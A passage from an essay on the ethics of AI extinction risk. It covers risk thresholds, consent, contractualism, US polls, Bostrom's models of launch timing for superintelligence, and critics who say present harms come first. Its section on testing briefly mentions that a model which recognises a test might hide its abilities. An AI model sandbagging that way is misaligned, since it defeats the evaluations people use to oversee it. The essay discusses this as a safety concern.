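Since no one can demand zero risk, the argument needs a threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, suggested a way to express one in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

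Häggström defines the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees too little reason to halt AI development. He also attributes the 2% to the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson expresses that hope in the same essay, but he defines the parameter as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. The difference matters because someone might accept a 2% risk to escape a larger one from war or climate change, but refuse a far smaller risk to learn more physics.

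A more basic problem with using the Faust parameter to guide policy is that it describes how much risk one person would accept. Faust staked his own soul, but a person's willingness to take a risk doesn't entitle them to impose it on a neighbour who would accept none. If each developer follows its own parameter, everyone ends up bearing the risk that the boldest developer finds acceptable.

Häggström warns against applying the threshold to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ:

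- After 10 releases, it is about 82%.
- After 35 releases, it is about 49%.
- After 100 releases, it is about 13%.

Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would limit each release to a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every release brings a fresh 2% risk even after all the earlier ones have proved harmless. If the main uncertainty is whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, several harmless releases are evidence that it is not, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But later models are more capable, so the early ones may have been harmless only because they were too weak to do much damage. In either case, a limit on risk has to cover all companies over the whole course of development, and no company can enforce that alone.

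Häggström says only that his own parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt the most dangerous work. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that accepting even that risk would be wholly inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

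A developer could reply that the true risk is much lower. Häggström says developers must show this before release, and he doubts that their current tests can do so. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will try, and people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they can already trust the model. Testing also requires the company to run the model internally, which exposes its staff to a system that may be dangerously good at manipulation. These are serious objections to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but they don't show that the risk is 10%, so much of Häggström's case depends on placing the burden of proof on developers.

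### Asking everyone

A simpler rule might be to require consent. A doctor who gives a patient a risky drug without asking has wronged the patient, even if the drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient with no medical training can veto some interventions against the will of many expert physicians.

A patient's refusal mainly affects the patient, but one person's refusal of a global technology would decide the matter for everyone. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, raises a dilemma that Häggström takes up. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But if people have no veto, some will bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent, because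 it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström accepts that the medical standard does not fit, because giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made much of the world rich. Aaronson similarly asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars and the Internet. He adds that now that people have tried generative AI, it is also fair to ask what right anyone has to take it away.

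This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that imposing a risk without consent is always wrong. Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and few people conclude that driving is wrong. But most pedestrians also benefit from road transport, and voters can lower the speed limit if they see too many deaths, whereas nobody could revise the rules after an extinction. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consent either. Aaronson mentions that 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT, but they were agreeing to use a product, and people who have never used it would die in the same catastrophe.

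### What each person could reasonably refuse

Contractualists ask what people could reasonably refuse, so they don't need everyone's actual agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Each objection has to come from a particular person's point of view, so the theory suits the complaint about gambling with people's lives.

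Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can count only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain that she, Scanlon and the philosopher Johann Frick all hold that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence, so someone who is never born has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this view, which implies that the victims of an AI catastrophe would be the people it killed.

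On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, the resulting extinction might wrong nobody, apart from any distress it caused, but an AI that killed everyone would wrong the people it killed. Finneron-Burns's two reasons have less clear implications for permanent disempowerment, since people might still live comfortably. A contractualist who wanted to condemn that outcome would probably need to count the loss of control itself as a further complaint of the living.

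Small risks are harder for contractualists. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but leads to medicines that lower each person's chance of an early death by two in a million. Everyone's prospects improve, so if contractualists judge the decision by each person's prospects beforehand, it is hard to see who could reasonably refuse.

Contractualists might instead look at what happens to the eventual victims, who lose their lives however small the risk was. Suppose a vaccine protects people from a serious disease but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each recipient, independently of the others. If 8 billion people take it, about 8,000 will almost certainly die. The AI model, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, also kills 8,000 people in expectation, but it will almost certainly kill nobody. A contractualist who focuses on actual victims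 could therefore find the vaccine harder to justify than the gamble with everyone's life, which is surely the wrong way round.

Judging by prospects seems more plausible, and the risks that worry Häggström are still wrong by that standard. A healthy 20-year-old who faces a 10% chance of death would need an enormous benefit in return, and faster medical progress probably isn't enough. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept the same risk. But contractualists do not simply count how many people gain, so the 20-year-old's objection could be decisive even if most people were willing to take the gamble.

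Because strict contractualists refuse to add up complaints, they also have trouble explaining why a disaster that kills 8 billion people is worse than one that kills a thousand. Each victim loses one life in either case. Contractualists can explain why each person has a claim against the gambler, but that is only part of what most people find terrible about extinction.

### Letting the public decide

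Häggström proposes democratic consent as a substitute for individual consent. He notes that even if the companies succeed, they will probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks that doing this without clear public agreement is unjust in itself. Real agreement would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he sees neither condition met at present.

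Democracies sometimes put people's lives at risk against their will, for example by going to war. This is tolerable partly because the losing side had a say and can try to reverse the decision later. No one could reverse a decision that led to extinction, so a bare majority is a much weaker justification for gambling with everyone's life than for raising a tax. American voters also cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria. The leading companies are mostly American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

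Still, a vote would be a large improvement on letting a few executives decide. It would also expose a division among opponents of the gamble. Those who object only to the lack of democratic consent should drop their objection if well-informed majorities around the world voted to go ahead, while those who think the risk would still wrong the outvoted minority need a further argument, such as the contractualist one.

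### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is a statement released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

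Because the two conditions are separate, the public could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the statement is not a ban in the usual sense and merely asks for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement's text fits this reading better, since safety measures alone would not lift the prohibition. But it doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed or how to measure it.

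The institute published a poll with the statement. Its pollster set out the method and results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a later survey with more pointed choices, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked a more general moral question. All three polls were American:

| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
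|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once it is proven safe and controllable; 16% ambiguous; 16% through normal business processes or as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
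| AI Policy Institute | Same sample | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same sample | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% ban; 66% guardrails |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 2,519 adults, October 2025 | Would creating AI be wrong regardless of the benefits? | 49.5% disagree |

The first poll, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found little support for the present race, with 5% wanting development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated this result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because the other 95% include people who were content with normal business development or had no clear view. The 64% who would forbid superhuman AI, either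 permanently or until it is proven safe, are better evidence for the statement's safety condition. The published results do not show whether people also wanted to require public approval.

Before answering, participants read that AI could bring enormous benefits and extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have made some of them more cautious. Ignorance does not seem to explain the opposition. Among people who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. People who work in AI viewed the companies more favorably, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

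In the second survey, a ban easily beat no regulation but lost badly to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for a ban looks more like a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but choosing guardrails over a ban doesn't mean accepting the gamble. The proposed ban covered every system more powerful than today's, well beyond superintelligence alone, and the guardrails had to stop AI from evading human control. Someone could consistently choose the guardrails and also sign the 2025 statement.

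*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64% figure, but that poll dates from May 2023 and measured something different. It found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which doesn't tell us whether they thought anyone should build superintelligence. Gallup provides better independent support for general caution. It found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while only 9% of all adults put speed first.

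These results do not necessarily conflict with the low priority that Americans gave to preventing extinction in the study by Coleman and colleagues. People can refuse to let a company endanger them without wanting their government to put that danger ahead of healthcare.

The 1,202 respondents to a survey by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland were somewhat closer to the informed public that Häggström wants. They were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic AI regulation that the survey tested, as well as a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons.

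## The view that delay also costs lives

Häggström's taxi passengers can easily refuse the jump because they lose only five minutes by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity would lose far more by refusing superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of a heart attack would eventually do so. He therefore rejects the common comparison between AI development and Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by declining to play.

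The comparison leaves out that a patient's children and society carry on when the patient dies untreated, whereas an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody. Bostrom sets this difference aside by taking a person-affecting view that counts only people who are alive now. He notes that most earlier work on the trade-off took the impersonal view, and he leaves that analysis for a later paper. On the online forum LessWrong, in comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out the parts one at a time.

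### The first model

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

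(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to one third.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. In the first example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, and q₀ equals q₁. If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold for the 20-year gain would rise from 33% to 67%.

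The result depends little on the figure of 1,400 years, since a life expectancy of 200 years would still give a threshold of 80%. It depends much more on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, so waiting can make sense, as it can for a patient who expects better surgeons next year. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Waiting a year cuts it to 45%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch by five percentage points for everyone still alive. That gain outweighs the loss of the 2.5% of people who, in the model, die during the year. If the risk is only 10% today, waiting a year lowers it by just one percentage point, while 2.5% of people still die before they have a chance of a very long life, so it is better to launch now.

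The break-even risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the break-even risk is about 19%. People who care only about their expected lifespan should therefore wait until the chance that launching would kill everyone has fallen to about 19%, and then launch.

An early launch is best when safety research is very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are best when its pace is in between. At a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch at once if safety never improves, because waiting would not reduce the risk. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough.

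Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety improves with time | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also, people discount later years by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
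| Also, extra years matter less the more a person has | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait before launch because it shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than the value of the decades people already expect to live. The prospect of a better quality of life after launch shortens the wait. If life would be much better, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

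In the last row, Bostrom allows for caution. He says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. But the correction is mild, because someone with the preferences he assumes would refuse that flip yet accept one where heads turned 40 remaining years into 103, which many people would probably also refuse. Even in this more cautious model, the launch goes ahead with a risk of 18% to 21% for the three higher starting risks in the table.

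The models also overstate the loss of life from a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. In the models, 2.5% die each year, or 200 million people, because everyone's risk of death stays constant. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the break-even risk in the simplest timing model falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's argument that delay loses lives still holds, but there is much less reason to hurry than his results suggest.

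### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligence is built, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause before launch is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

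If the technology is still five years away and someone could speed it up, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that launching when tests go well and waiting when they go badly is better than setting a fixed date, provided that the people in charge let the results change their plans.

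The recommended pauses end exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends, so the advice depends heavily on a guess about when safety research will be most productive. That guess is reasonable because engineers learn more from a working machine than from a design. But following the advice also means postponing most of the caution until a system that might kill everyone already exists, when stopping could be hardest.

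### Who gets the extra years

The models give every survivor the same gain. Suppose instead that a successful launch let one person in ten live for 1,400 years and left everyone else with the 40 they would have had anyway. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk below 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fears that powerful people will align the AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever.

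Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, an 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years would benefit from launching at any risk below 71%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the limit would be 25%. A contractualist could side with the 20-year-old and so reject these calculations without giving any weight to future generations.

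Bostrom thinks people who object that an 80-year-old has already had a full life are confusing age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The patient in the surgery comparison also has no other treatment, whereas medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to the level he expects from superintelligence before anyone launched it. It would grow to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future less. But he treats this as a side case and does not estimate how likely it is. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce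 deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Yet in his models, death rates drop the moment superintelligence arrives.

### What people want, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the push for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He doubts that most people share the preferences in Bostrom's models. He thinks an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and that most would find the question absurd.

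The researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection on LessWrong, that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of their own life-years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for family could favor either a slower or a faster launch, since grandparents may want to delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. This answers the worry about children who are already alive. He conceded that the wish for the world to go on would need the impersonal analysis he had set aside. But the people who have this wish are alive now, so even a person-affecting view could count it if it gave weight to what people want as well as how long and how well they live.

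Even a weak wish of this kind would make a large difference. Another commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this sacrifice would extend the wait from about 9 years to nearly 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Some of Bostrom's defenders on the forum doubt that people care much about the distant future, and point to falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions. They are probably right that few people are longtermists, but someone can be willing to give up a tenth of a very long life without being one.

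Häggström also complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. When Kulveit raised the same problem about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds, and that an analysis of AI can likewise be useful whoever ends up deciding. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a surgeon may not operate on 8 billion people without their consent just because the average patient would benefit.

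### What the 97% figure means

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his x could stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that dies. A LessWrong commenter objected that, if x is the share, the first model implies it is better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He never meant it to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model does not account for how gains and losses are distributed, and it gives a person's thousandth year of life the same value as their next year, so he went on to build more complicated models. He added that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

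The paper partly supports him, since it states that its analysis does not imply any particular policy. But its abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a reader could reasonably take this as a claim about acceptable risk. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects to them. He worries in particular that the paper will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written of AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade.

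Häggström is less fair when he reports that an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice in the models at a 95% risk. This result holds only if safety research makes little or no progress and people do not discount later years. With no safety progress and a 3% discount rate, the best choice at that risk is never to launch.

### The contrast with 2003

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. In the simplest timing model from 2026, the same reduction justifies a delay of about five months when the risk is already low.

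The gap comes from whose interests Bostrom counts. On the impersonal view, deaths during a delay are a real loss, but people born later can still enjoy nearly all of the same future. If only people now alive count, nobody can take the place of those who die, and a delay of about a century would leave almost none of the intended beneficiaries alive. Häggström acknowledges that Bostrom has not become more optimistic about the danger.

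Delay also carries risk on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs such background dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered disease and other threats have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1%. That is far longer than the eight months in Bostrom's comparable model, but far shorter than millions of years. The result assumes that safety research keeps improving at the same pace for decades. If progress slowed, the wait could be shorter or the risk at launch higher.

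Longtermists have another reason to worry about delay, because a pause might never end, and Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He also warns that a pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or require enforcement that drifts towards totalitarianism. Computer hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead dangerously when the pause ends. He thinks a voluntary pause by the leading developer would carry fewer of these dangers than a global ban. But it would last only until a competitor caught up, and he estimates the current lead at a few months at most.

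## The view that present harms come first

Bostrom and Häggström disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Many people who study AI's effects on society think the discussion should start with present harms instead. AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, discrimination and fake pornography, and they believe the victims have a stronger claim to help than the possible victims of a future disaster.

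The dispute became public within days of the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, Fox Business reports in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their position, as summarised in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), is that the harms are already here and "follow from the acts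 of people and corporations". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote a *Nature* editorial from June 2023 urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

### Why present victims might have the stronger claim

People who argue that present harms should come first often list those harms. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist, list harms including discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through software that manages workers, and the often traumatic job of labelling toxic text so that chatbots will not produce it. Such lists rest on four different reasons for giving present harms priority, some better than others.

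One argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain. Police have already arrested the wrong person because of a faulty face match, so nobody has to estimate the probability that this will happen. Researchers can study how it happened and test a remedy, but they cannot yet test a remedy for superintelligence because there is nothing to test it on.

The victims of present harms are also identifiable. A man who spent a night in a cell can say what he lost and ask for compensation, but nobody can identify the particular people whom a safer AI model would save in 2035.

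Another reason to put present harms first is accountability. If people and corporations cause harm, someone can order them to stop and to pay compensation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) strengthen this argument by appealing to rights. They hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. A landlord whose software rejects Black tenants wrongs those tenants, and donating to research on extinction risk doesn't excuse him.

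Present harms fall largely on people who are already disadvantaged. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. They argue that a fair transition to a society that relies on AI requires special attention to groups that earlier changes left behind. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

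These writers disagree about how seriously to take long-term risks. Hanna and Bender call the extinction scenario a fantasy. Jecker and colleagues want to take it seriously alongside other concerns. Loi and colleagues also accept that long-term risks matter, but refuse to let those risks override present rights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A case from the Netherlands illustrates all four reasons. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who suspected fraud could demand back everything a family had received, sometimes because of a missing signature. Between 2005 and 2019 they wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents.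 Many faced debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, writing in Time, say the Dutch tax administration replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency. It was easy to find who was responsible. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, a total of at least €780 million for 26,000 people. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

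It is less clear how much of the harm the model caused. Officials were making false accusations eight years before they had the model, and a harsh reading of the law, not the software, turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. This supports DAIR's point that people are answerable for what automated systems do, but it also means even a perfect law on AI would have prevented only part of the damage.

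Jecker and colleagues mention a much smaller case, in which an American court fined a lawyer $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. The harm was certain, the people affected were easy to name, and the court held someone responsible. Yet hardly anyone would consider this case as urgent as the Dutch scandal, where the victims lost far more and many were immigrants with little money. So how badly people suffer, and how badly off they already were, seem to matter more than whether the harm is certain or someone can be held responsible.

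### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also distrust the people who give the warnings. Jecker and colleagues use a standard definition of a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. An executive who warns of extinction may have several such interests. Investors may decide that a product powerful enough to cause extinction must be very valuable. The executive gains prestige as a responsible person who knows of a grave danger. A frightened government is also likely to ask the people who understand the technology to help write the rules. Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI executives made when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023, and call those commitments "toothless".

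Funders can have interests too. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Elon Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023, four months after the institute's pause letter. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters.

Loi and colleagues make a cleverer version of the charge. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits continue if the AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. Talking about the risk and paying for research on it are convenient in this way, but the measures that many of the same people have demanded are not. A six-month pause would cost a frontier company far more than a rule against biased hiring software, and a ban on superintelligence could destroy much of its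 value.

The usual reply is that many signatories of the extinction statement, including the professors, have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the month the statement was released, to speak freely. The reply answers the charge about profits, but academics still have an interest in careers and grants. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, objects that talk of catastrophe leads investors to fund philosophers who work on catastrophe. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

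A second reply is that a company trying to enrich itself would be unlikely to ask the government to regulate its industry. But it might if the rules kept out competitors, which is the "regulatory capture" that David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking. It is better to judge a proposal by its content than by its backers' motives. A licence that every small developer must buy would protect the leading companies, while a limit on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict them.

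Price and Connelly compare the scientists who warn about AI to Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before the launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, his managers overruled him, and seven people died. Price and Connelly conclude that institutions should ignore attacks on a warner's character unless those attacks are relevant to whether the advice is credible.

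The comparison with Boisjoly suits Hinton better than it suits a chief executive. Boisjoly spoke against his employer's interest when he asked for the launch to be stopped, whereas the executives who signed the extinction statement kept releasing AI systems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Some would reply that a less careful company would then take the lead. Still, it is reasonable to give a warning less weight when the person giving it acts as if it were false.

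A conflict of interest can't show that the warning is false, and the critics have conflicts as well. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues against making extinction a global priority, and one of the four is a vice president at Google, which would lose a great deal if governments restricted advanced AI. Price and Connelly have both held senior posts at the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Excluding everyone with an interest in the answer would leave few experts to consult.

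### The objection from the global South

Many writers from or concerned with the global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) see the focus on extinction as another case of rich countries deciding which suffering matters. Daily Maverick (2022), a South African newspaper, complains that longtermists' priorities may have nothing to do with the poverty, conflict and climate change that Africa faces now. It quotes an early version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which they wrote that people evaluating actions could often ignore, at first, all effects in the next 100 or even 1,000 years. They later deleted the sentence.

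Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, go further and claim that AI already exposes people there to dangers of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones in the extinction debate. They give three kinds of example:

- **Military:** A United Nations panel reported that armed forces in Libya had used weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves against retreating fighters.
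- **Economic:** Chatbots threaten call-centre jobs in countries such as the Philippines. Bots handled under 10% of the work before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021.
- **Environmental:** Poorer countries supply many of the minerals for AI hardware, and receive much of the electronic waste.

These harms are serious, but the examples do not establish the claim about magnitude. Losing a call-centre job can ruin a family without threatening the survival of a population. Singh and Vale are more convincing when they say that the same shock does more damage where the state is weak and people have no savings, so a risk that seems moderate to people in London may be severe for people in Manila.

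Those who put present harms first are also right that the debate has left many people out. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the guidance, and no African or South American country appeared. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that the label "worst case" depends on who is speaking. The worst case they consider more realistic is that a few rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and everyone else has to live under them.

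As a reason to put catastrophe second, the objection works well against someone who would let people die of malaria today for the sake of people a million years from now. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill concedes that longtermism supports moving resources from the global poor to preventing existential risk. The objection has much less force against the argument that companies may not gamble with living people, because most living people are in the global South. They would die in the same catastrophe, having had the least say in it and probably the least benefit from the technology. Abungu, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argues that these countries have their own reasons to worry about the most advanced systems.

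Jecker and colleagues suggest replacing utilitarian calculations with African ideas of solidarity. They read *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic that bases morality on community, as allowing people to put their own family first, and so to favour those alive now. But they also cite a philosopher who finds in African thought the idea of a single community of past, present and future generations. Such an ethic would reject calculations based on the number of lives, but it might well forbid letting the community die out.

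### Longtermism as an ideology

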